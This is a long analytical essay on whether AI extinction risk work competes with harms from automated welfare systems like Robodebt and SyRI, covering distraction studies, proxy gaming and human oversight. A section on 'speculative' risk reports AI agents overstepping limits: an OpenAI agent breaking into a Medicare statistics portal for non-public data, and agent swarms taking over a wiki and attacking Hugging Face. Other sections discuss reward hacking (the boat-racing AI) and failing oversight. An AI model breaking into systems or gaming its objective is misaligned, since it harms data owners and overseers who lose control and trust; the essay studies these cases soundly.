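Critics can reply that a threshold of 5 in 100 million is a reason to distrust the method. Anyone can describe a terrible enough outcome and claim that their project makes it very slightly less likely. Nobody can prove them wrong, so the project will rank above every legal aid office. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the promise until the expected reward is worth more than the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with multiplying the probability by the reward.

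In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, defends attention to unlikely disasters against this kind of objection. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

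Price calls Pascal's mugging a reasonable objection in general, but thinks it irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that leading scientists give for disaster are far from tiny. That reply addresses the size of the risk but not how much one project reduces it, which is where the tiny number in the break-even calculation comes from. Someone could accept a 5 per cent risk and still have no reason to believe that a given grant lowers it by 5 in 100 million.

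Price also has an answer to Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that figures like the 5 per cent are only personal judgements. He points out that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgement, and that NASA had no large statistical trials either. He concedes that the cases differ, because the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed, while no one has yet built the kind of AI that people fear. His rule is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Price himself wants people to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

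### Duties to the people harmed

Müller and Spielkamp's other objection, that rights don't belong in such calculations, fits Robodebt well. When Deanna Amato took the Commonwealth to court, it made no difference whether the government could have done more good with her money elsewhere, because a government that takes money unlawfully has to stop and pay it back.

The objection is strongest against whoever is doing the harm. It is weaker as advice to a charitable foundation or a graduate student who has wronged nobody and is choosing a problem to work on, and much of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is about people in that position. Human rights law also allows some weighing of benefits against harms, since the fair-balance test that SyRI failed compares a public benefit with a private harm.

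Many people also feel a stronger duty to a victim they can identify, such as Amato, who received a debt notice, than to a larger number of strangers who each face a small risk. A catastrophe would kill everyone, but nobody can identify a person whom a particular research grant saved. But this preference favours compensation over prevention. In 2014 nobody could have named the people whom Robodebt would pursue, and a critic who wants to stop the next such scheme is also protecting people who cannot yet be named.

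The critic's better answer appeals to fairness. The next scheme's likely victims belong to a group that governments have repeatedly wronged, and people already harmed by badly made systems arguably have a claim to be protected first. Adding up lives leaves this out, because it gives 400 lives the same value whoever they belong to. The claim is serious, but it can't be unlimited, since extinction would kill benefit claimants along with everyone else.

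### Remedies that people already know

Critics of automated welfare can also argue that their remedies work, since court cases led to the end of both Robodebt and SyRI, while nobody can point to a comparable success in reducing the risk of extinction.

Certainty makes little difference to the break-even calculation. If the welfare campaign works nine times out of ten, its value falls from 400 lives to 360, and the rival needs to lower the risk of extinction by 4.5 in 100 million instead of 5. The greater advantage of a known remedy is that people find out whether it worked. A lawyer who loses a case can change the argument and try again, whereas a safety researcher could spend a career on a method without learning whether it would work when it was needed.

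The figure of nine in ten may be too high, however. Australian officials continued Robodebt despite legal warnings, so ignorance does not explain their failure to stop it. Known remedies can also go unused, as Australia's stalled reform of automated decisions shows.

Some critics extend the point about known remedies to human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out their reasoning as the "Argument from Human Frailty". According to this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and greed. Society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios in which machines take over. Robodebt would suit this argument because it was a simple calculation used by a careless institution.

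Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent system. The welfare cases are a poor guide to that situation because Australia could abandon Robodebt after about four years and repay the money, though it could not undo the deaths. The legal remedies that the critics rely on all came after the harm.

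### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

Someone who rejects all such sums could still object to talk of extinction if it drew attention away from present harm. Häggström describes two possibilities. The public may have a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, in which case AI ethics loses whatever attention AI safety gains. Or news about one danger could make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, and AI ethics might then gain more attention than it loses. Which happens is an empirical question.

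The largest test so far is a set of three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

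As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a scale of 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harm. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 0.05.

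| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
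| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases in concern, and one of these is the only effect that is clearly statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, is larger than any of the increases but just misses the usual cut-off for significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more exact than their title.

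Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. This fits the findings of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk mobilised them less than any other theme, while threats to jobs and to children mobilised them most. If talk of extinction moves the public so little, it probably doesn't distract people much from other concerns.

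The experiments are limited because participants read a few headlines once and rated the risks soon afterwards, which is very different from following a year of news coverage. Participants could also rate both risks highly, whereas a person with one donation to make has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, to say which policies they supported. Those answers would come closer to a real choice, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

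Two smaller studies from 2023 had similar results. Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after that spring's extinction warnings. Google searches for its leading advocates and organisations mostly held steady or rose, and the advocates continued to gain Twitter followers. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, US$1.33 million over three years, compared with US$570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and privacy. But Grunewald also found that searches for copyright tended to fall when searches for existential risk rose, and that three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit concerned subjects related to existential risk.

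He calls each of these indicators weak. Interest in all AI topics was growing quickly in 2023, so AI ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so his data, which end in December 2023, may miss an effect on funding.

In the other study, an experiment whose abstract appears on BlueDot's website, D. Friedrich asked 82 people, mostly or entirely students, about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who answered the safety questions first were more supportive of policies against bias, and people who worried about one tended to worry about the other (a correlation of 0.28). The result is only suggestive because the sample was small, and some respondents may have wanted to seem consistent after expressing concern about AI.

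### What the studies leave unmeasured

The strongest complaints about distraction concern institutions, and a survey of the public can't test them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi, whose results don't show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention or the political agenda. It contrasts those results with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

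To test this for automated welfare, a researcher would need to know whether officials who might have examined benefit systems went to work on advanced models instead. It would also help to know whether legislators dropped a bill on automated decisions to make time for one on AI safety. Nolan and Maryam feared that Britain's AI Safety Institute would cause this kind of displacement. Grunewald's figures on grants are a start, but they cover a handful of American organisations, and none of these studies tracked how officials spent their time.

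Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of displacement in legislation. They cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. A few examples can't show what legislators would have done otherwise, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

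Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has abandoned the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had supported neither the claim that individuals would be distracted nor the separate claim that the coalitions that influence policy would be. He also thought the two camps had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they were unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgement, but it carries more weight because he had previously argued the opposite.

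### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström finds that demands for the other camp to be quiet come mostly from AI ethics. The few exceptions he mentions are an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hinton's ranking of the risks. He reports that the safety researchers he talks to almost never resent AI ethicists' work, but are annoyed at being told that their own subject is pernicious.

The asymmetry probably follows from what each camp believes. A person who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy will see any money spent on preventing it as wasted. A person who fears extinction can still think that biased welfare software is a real but smaller problem, and so has less reason to want anyone silenced. But politeness doesn't guarantee a fair share of resources, since a foundation that relied on the break-even sum could stop funding work on welfare software without ever criticising it.

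Some safety advocates deny that the camps need to compete. Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms share causes. These include commercial pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of building systems that reliably do what people intend. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which they say the tax authority replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency. They recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and more public money for research on safety and social effects.

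The Dutch case supports Brauner and Chan's argument about accountability more than their argument about design, because a more reliable model would not have changed the harsh rules or the financial incentive that Amnesty described. They also concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. An audit law could serve both purposes, but a researcher who spends a year on controlling superintelligent systems cannot spend that year on benefit claims.

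### Does "speculative" still fit?

In 2023, critics who called the dangers of advanced AI speculative could fairly say that AI systems escaped their operators' control mainly in thought experiments and laboratory tests. By late 2026 there had been real incidents, including one at Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink.

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After trying and failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

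OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor.

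Other cases involved many agents at once. Fortune (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The takeover closely resembled an attack by other OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI confirmed the German incident only after Reuters reported it. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) that July said researchers had previously demonstrated such failures in controlled settings, and that OpenAI's agents had now provided "a much more concrete operational example".

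It is therefore no longer speculative that AI agents sometimes break into computer systems their operators never told them to enter, or that the operators can take weeks to notice. The delay is also weak evidence against Richards and colleagues' claim that people would see an AI catastrophe coming, though people would notice a machine taking over factories or weapons much more easily than a breach of a statistics portal.

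Extinction remains speculative in that nobody has measured its probability. On the published account, the Medicare agent was looking for data to complete its task. Nothing in that account suggests that it sought power or resisted being shut down, and Services Australia started securing the portal within days of reading the email. To infer a risk of extinction from such incidents, one has to assume that agents will become far more capable, that these failures will persist as capabilities grow, and that people will be unable to recover from one. The incidents make the second assumption more plausible but provide little evidence for the third.

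If dangers are ranked by documented harm, Robodebt still belongs far above the Medicare breach. The statistics the agent took in that breach have since been made public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Yet within two months of learning about the breach, the government announced an AI safety regulator with the power to enforce significant penalties. It also plans to make companies quickly report "misaligned behavior" by their models.

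Critics could cite this as a better example of distraction than any they had in 2023, because the reforms that were supposed to follow Robodebt are unfinished. To prove it, they would have to show that the new plans took officials or parliamentary time away from those reforms. The Royal Commission had reported more than three years before the Australian government learned of the breach, so the breach can't explain most of the delay.

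## Were Robodebt and SyRI examples of proxy gaming?

Someone worried about advanced AI can cite Robodebt without arguing that extinction matters more than wrongful debts. They need only claim that more capable AI may fail in the same way. In one version of this claim, the failure is proxy gaming, in which an organisation gets more of a measurable stand-in for its goal but less of the goal itself. If Robodebt was proxy gaming, it was an early, small example of a problem that safety researchers expect to get worse.

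### Robodebt as "misaligned" AI

The clearest statement of this view appeared in Crikey, an Australian news site, in July 2023, a few days before the Royal Commission reported. The writer called Robodebt an example of what can go wrong "when AI ambitions are misaligned". On this account, the government gave a program the goal of detecting non-compliance, and the program pursued it without regard for human values. The writer argued that AI systems had become powerful much faster than people had learned to align them, meaning to make them work for people and support human goals, and so urged governments to invest in alignment, safety and regulation.

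The article describes Robodebt incorrectly. It uses the word "trained" and attributes the program to the Australian Taxation Office. Nobody trained Robodebt, which belonged to Centrelink and did little more than compare records and divide annual income by 26. The tax office only supplied data. A reader's comment also quotes the article as calling Robodebt a "machine-learning program", though that phrase is no longer in the text.

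Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, corrected the mistake that same month. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes him calling the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He has an interest in AI's reputation, and in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, he urged the country to engage with the technology. But he is right that the software was not AI, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* agrees, though it still treats the scheme as a cautionary tale about automation. In May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence is a Dangerous Oxymoron* (Turk, 2026), an article for the Australian Greens, still called the scheme "AI-based".

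The error weakens the article's main recommendation. Much alignment research tries to shape what a trained system ends up pursuing, but Robodebt was not a trained system, and phoning the employer would have done more good. Another reader of the Crikey article thought that calling all software AI also creates a problem for people worried about advanced AI, because it makes the dangers peculiar to real AI easier to overlook.

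A simple program can still serve a badly chosen goal, so the comparison with proxy gaming might hold even if the label doesn't. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) offers a plainer explanation, that even simple automated systems carry the biases of the people and policies that produce them.

### A healthcare algorithm in an argument about catastrophe

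*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes a similar argument about a different present harm. It describes proxy gaming as one way that people could lose control of an AI system. Designers often can't specify or measure exactly what they want, so they give the system an approximate goal, and the system finds a way to meet that goal without achieving what they wanted.

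Two of their examples fully fit this description. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat's tail to reduce the number of rats. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It never finished the race, but it scored more points than it could have by racing.

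Another of their examples is American software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software estimated a patient's risk partly from recent healthcare costs. But the American healthcare system spends more on white patients than on Black patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software identified fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, also cites this research under proxy gaming, so a well-known finding about racial bias is now part of the case for worrying about much more powerful systems.

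Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a more intelligent AI will find more unexpected ways to get a high score, and that people will give it more power to use those methods as they automate more of society. In the worst case they imagine, a very powerful agent pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, without regard for human life.

The hospital software fits poorly beside the boat because it exploited no loophole. It was designed to predict costs, and its manufacturer defended it as accurate for that purpose, according to Omar in *Unaccountable AI*. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats the case as a measurement problem. The designers could not observe patients' need for care directly, so they used cost, which is easy to look up. This substitution hides the fact that patients with worse access to care cost less than others with the same needs. *Algorithmic Fairness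 in Business Analytics* (2022) also discusses the case as one of proxies and mismeasurement.

However, hospitals also used the scores to select patients for the programme. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The hospitals therefore favoured people because they scored highly on a faulty measure.

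*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested what happens when a model predicts that measure from more information. It compared a simple model with a complex one, both trained to predict patients' future medical costs. At every programme size, the simple model found more of the patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients. The paper attributes this to the simple model ranking people with high expected needs above people with high expected spending. This is good evidence for a modest version of the safety argument, that fitting a bad measure more closely can make decisions worse even when the software is not searching for loopholes.

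### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses the worry as a mathematical model. A person cares about L features of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of those features, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so every possible state of the world s must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, and past some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps raising the proxy regardless of how this affects the person's utility.

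Their own example is a social media company that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the company builds its proxy from revenue and engagement.

According to the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every feature that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

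The gains might outweigh the losses, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give the person at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

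The philosopher Sven Neth thinks these conditions miss the point. His simplest example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be no more than 20. A robot that counts only happiness will end with beauty at zero and happiness at about 4.25. Whether that is a loss depends on the start:

- from 3 of each, total utility falls from 6 to 4.25
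- from 2 of each, total utility rises from 4 to 4.25

So the same proxy can damage a good situation and improve a poor one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can obviously fail in those cases too. Under the test he proposes instead, pursuing a proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one.

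Robodebt plausibly meets that test. The omitted feature could be protection from bills for money one doesn't owe, which caseworkers' checks partly provided before 2016. If a benefits system without that protection would be worse than the old one however much money it raised, then any system that pursued money alone would eventually do harm. But the theorem describes only the long run, so it doesn't predict that the harm would come within the four years or so that Robodebt lasted.

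The model's remedy fits Robodebt less well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person should watch the results and regularly revise the proxy or switch the robot off. This can work if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the controls. Robodebt met both requirements. Its software could not stop anyone from changing it or switching it off, but officials kept it running despite legal warnings. Neth notes that institutions may have reasons to keep using a failing proxy, but his theory does not cover this problem.

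Another assumption of the model is that the person who controls the robot is the one harmed when the proxy fails. Robodebt mainly harmed claimants, who had no control over it. Graycar and Masters (2021) even argue in *A failure of artificial intelligence* that the process was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise them. If so, the scheme's results were fairly close to its aims, and a better proxy would not have helped.

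### Three stand-ins in the welfare cases

At least three quantities in the two cases were proxies. Neth distinguishes subset proxies, which count only some of the things that matter, from correlated proxies, which measure something else that tends to go along with what matters. The formal model above was built for subset proxies, but Neth shows that the first theorem can also cover correlated ones.

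| Stand-in | What it stood in for | Kind of proxy | What selected for high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged income | Income in each fortnight | Correlated | Nothing |
| Debts raised | Correct payments | Mainly subset | The department's pursuit of savings |
| SyRI risk score | Fraud | Correlated | A preset cut-off |

Averaged income was a bad measurement from the first day, before anyone had a chance to exploit it, and it would have been just as wrong if the government had not wanted any money. In Hanoi, by contrast, a rat's tail was decent evidence of a dead rat until officials started paying for tails. The Hanoi case is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

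Debts raised are the closest match to the proxy in the formal model. A benefits agency has to recover overpayments and leave alone anyone who owes nothing. Counting debts measures only the first task, and measures it poorly, because a false debt adds as much to the total as a real one. The government also created pressure to increase the total by announcing how much it hoped to recover. But that pressure came from people, and the software had no access to the total and no means of raising it.

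### Selection can make a bad measure worse

Gaming requires something that selects for the measure, but this can be a person, a rule or a machine, and it doesn't need to be intelligent. In a hypothetical example, an agency's software has flagged 40 people. Twenty of them owe A$1,000 each. The other 20 owe nothing, but averaging makes each of them appear to owe A$5,850, as it did for the worker who lost a job halfway through the year. The agency has enough staff to pursue only 20 people.

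| People pursued | Apparent debt | Debt really owed |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 largest apparent debts | A$117,000 | A$0 |
| 20 chosen at random (on average) | A$68,500 | A$10,000 |
| All 40, if there were enough staff | A$137,000 | A$20,000 |

A random choice would include about ten real debtors. Choosing the largest debts looks 71 per cent more productive, but every dollar of those debts is false and none of the 20 real debtors is chosen. The software did the same division in each case, but the agency made the error worse by acting on the largest results, which in this group were large only because they were wrong. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

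The result would be different if the 20 real debtors had each earned A$1,000 every fortnight without declaring it, and so owed A$11,700 each. Choosing the 20 largest debts would then find all of them and nobody else, and the agency would recover A$234,000 that people really owed. Ranking by size makes matters worse only if the false debts tend to be larger than the real ones. To know whether that was true of Robodebt, a researcher would need the real fortnightly earnings of a large sample of the people it pursued, and would need to know how the department chose whom to pursue first.

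Robodebt did involve another kind of selection, because it averaged income only for people who didn't or couldn't correct the record. People with old payslips could clear a false debt, so the false debts that remained fell mostly on people without them. This selection didn't depend on the size of the debt, but it made the remaining cases less reliable than they would have been if everyone had kept perfect records.

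Selection still differs from what the boat-racing AI did. The agency in the example chooses among 40 existing results, whereas the AI found a way of scoring that its designers had never considered. A version of Robodebt that searched in this way might have found that letters sent to old addresses get fewer replies, which leads to more averaging and therefore more debt. It might then have used old addresses more often. The real software could not have discovered this, but an official could have. An official who made letters harder to answer in order to raise more debts would have been gaming the measure, just as the residents of Hanoi did.

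### SyRI and the other meaning of "proxy"

Safety researchers do not seem to have presented SyRI as a case of proxy gaming. The closest work is *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin. It studies dangers that could arise when many AI agents interact. It mentions Robodebt only in a list of harmful systems, but SyRI is its central example.

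Darius and colleagues imagine a future welfare state in which government AI agents assess claims submitted by citizens' own AI agents. One government agent labels a person high-risk, and others receive the label without the reasons for it and treat it as fact. Because these agents use similar data and methods, they reach similar conclusions and treat their agreement as confirmation. The person ends up with a poor reputation across the whole government, although nobody designed a system for scoring citizens. Darius and colleagues consider this scenario plausible but say that, as far as they know, welfare systems do not yet use such networks of agents.

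SyRI shows how the label "proxy gaming" might be misapplied to a different problem, proxy discrimination. Information such as a person's address can indirectly reveal ethnicity or income, so a system can disadvantage a group even if its designers remove ethnicity from the data. In proxy discrimination, the proxy stands in for a characteristic that the system isn't supposed to use, while in proxy gaming it stands in for the goal. A system could have either fault without the other. For example, a perfect measure of fraud would leave nothing to game, but officials could still apply it only in poor districts.

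Darius and colleagues also claim more about SyRI than the court established. They write that merely living in a particular neighbourhood was enough to raise a person's risk score, but the judges never saw the model and found only a risk of discrimination. According to the record, the State used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. A person's address therefore affected whether SyRI examined them at all, which is a serious complaint but a different one from the claim that it raised their score.

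They come closest to describing proxy gaming when they discuss how the imagined agents would share out resources. These agents would typically pursue a narrow measure, such as efficiency or detected fraud, and count refusing support as a success because it saved money. More surveillance of a district would also uncover more offences there, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

SyRI's claimants had made much the same point about districts. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people claiming benefits, and 5 per cent of them in each district are breaking the rules. Inspectors check 400 people in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 20 offenders and 5. The first district now looks four times as bad, so the next year the inspectors make all 500 checks there and find 25 offenders. This is unfair to the first district, which now receives all the scrutiny, and the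 inspectors are mistaken about where the fraud is. But it isn't proxy gaming, because the number of offenders caught, which is the measure they care about, was 25 in both years.

SyRI's risk score more plausibly involved proxy gaming because it had a cut-off. If high scores came mostly from errors, the cut-off would have concentrated those errors among the hits, as in the example of the 40 debts. But the State kept the model secret, and staff reviewed the hits before they became reports, so nobody outside the government can tell whether this happened.

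The State withheld SyRI's indicators because it worried that citizens would game them. Darius and colleagues similarly expect that, in their scenario, citizens' agents would learn to frame requests strategically or hold back data. The government's agents might then treat such careful behaviour as suspicious in itself.

### How much of the comparison survives

The comparison to proxy gaming holds in a weak form. In Robodebt, an institution acted on a bad measure at great scale while under pressure to produce more of what it measured. The example of the 40 debts shows how such pressure can turn an ordinary error into a much worse one, and the research on hospital software found a similar effect in real patient data. A safety researcher can fairly use Robodebt to explain why the choice of measure matters. SyRI is a poor example of this because its best-documented faults were secrecy and a lack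 of safeguards.

Robodebt doesn't support the prediction that more capable systems will game their goals more. A more capable program could have made averaging unnecessary by reading payslips and contacting employers. But if it had been rewarded for every dollar of debt, it would have had an incentive to avoid finding those payslips. Robodebt's program could neither gather this evidence nor respond to such an incentive, so its history can't show which effect would have been stronger.

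Better evidence for that prediction has to come from systems that can search for ways to raise a score, as the boat-racing AI did, and from comparing weaker systems with stronger ones.

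## What do the cases show about human oversight of automated decisions?

The safety reading also implies that if officials failed to stop a scheme as simple as Robodebt, they will presumably do worse at supervising software they cannot follow. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works to reduce existential risk, has made a version of this argument to government and cites the Robodebt Royal Commission in support of its proposals.

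### Good Ancestors and the chess player

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 on a framework for automated decisions in government services (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*). *Automated Decision-Making* summarises the reply from the charity Good Ancestors, which mainly argued that requiring a person to review or approve what an automated system proposes (a "human in the loop") is not enough for meaningful oversight, especially as systems become more capable. The charity thinks officials need tools for checking AI, just as engineers need precision instruments to check machined parts because their eyes aren't good enough.

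The charity Good Ancestors wants the Australian government to announce that it will buy the best tools for "scalable oversight", meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. It also wants an Australian AI safety institute to provide technical expertise. Good Ancestors says the institute is necessary to deliver on Recommendation 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which asked the government to consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In its summary, the charity does not discuss how oversight of Robodebt failed.

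Good Ancestors Policy's earlier submission to a state parliament, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), explained why human review would stop working. The state's rules made a human accountable for decisions that AI supported. Good Ancestors agreed with this arrangement but doubted that it could last, and offered an analogy with chess.

When a weak chess program suggests a move, a skilled player can compare it with other moves, choose one and explain the choice. As the program improves, the player becomes less able to judge its suggestions, and overruling it often leads to worse results in tests. Eventually the player cannot explain why the program recommended a move, and so cannot explain agreeing to it. Speed and volume make this worse, since nobody could explain every move in thousands of simultaneous games.

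A hypothetical example shows how overruling a highly accurate system can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a reviewer gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases right, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right.

| Software's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Reviewer right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 380 | 240 | 140 |
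| 99% | 206 | 8 | 198 |

The reviewer should have the last word with the weaker software. With the stronger software, the same rule would raise the number of errors from 10 to 200. The reviewer still spots 8 of the software's 10 errors but also raises 198 false alarms, and a good oversight tool would help distinguish the real errors from the false alarms.

Robodebt was even weaker than the software in the top row, because averaging was wrong for most of the people assessed this way. A caseworker with payslips would have been right almost every time they disagreed with Robodebt. The analogy fits better on volume. Before the scheme, compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). At that rate, they would have needed more than 50 years to check everyone who received a Robodebt letter. The department could have bought better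 tools, which is a technical solution, but it could also have hired more staff or sent fewer letters.

### The checks that remained

Robodebt removed the caseworkers' check, but several others remained, and some of them produced clear warnings.

Some concerns about Robodebt came from staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations about the proposal because nobody had tested it with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to hold the proposal back. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, adds that other public servants told the royal commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some had left the public service.

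Lawyers also warned the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised it that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ reports. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but SBS reports that it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. A witness named Brown told the commission that the 2014 advice should have ended the proposal immediately.

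The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that an official had also misled the policy department, Social Services, in 2015, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. Of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, it found that one other official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct.

By September 2017 people were openly questioning whether averaging was legal. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that the lawyers at Social Services responded by seeking advice that would justify it. Legal advice is easier to treat as if it had never been given while it remains a draft, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they hadn't.

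The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where claimants could contest their debts, rejected income averaging in individual cases well before the government's concession in 2019. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia bring tribunal cases with important legal implications to senior officers' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security rulings so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them.

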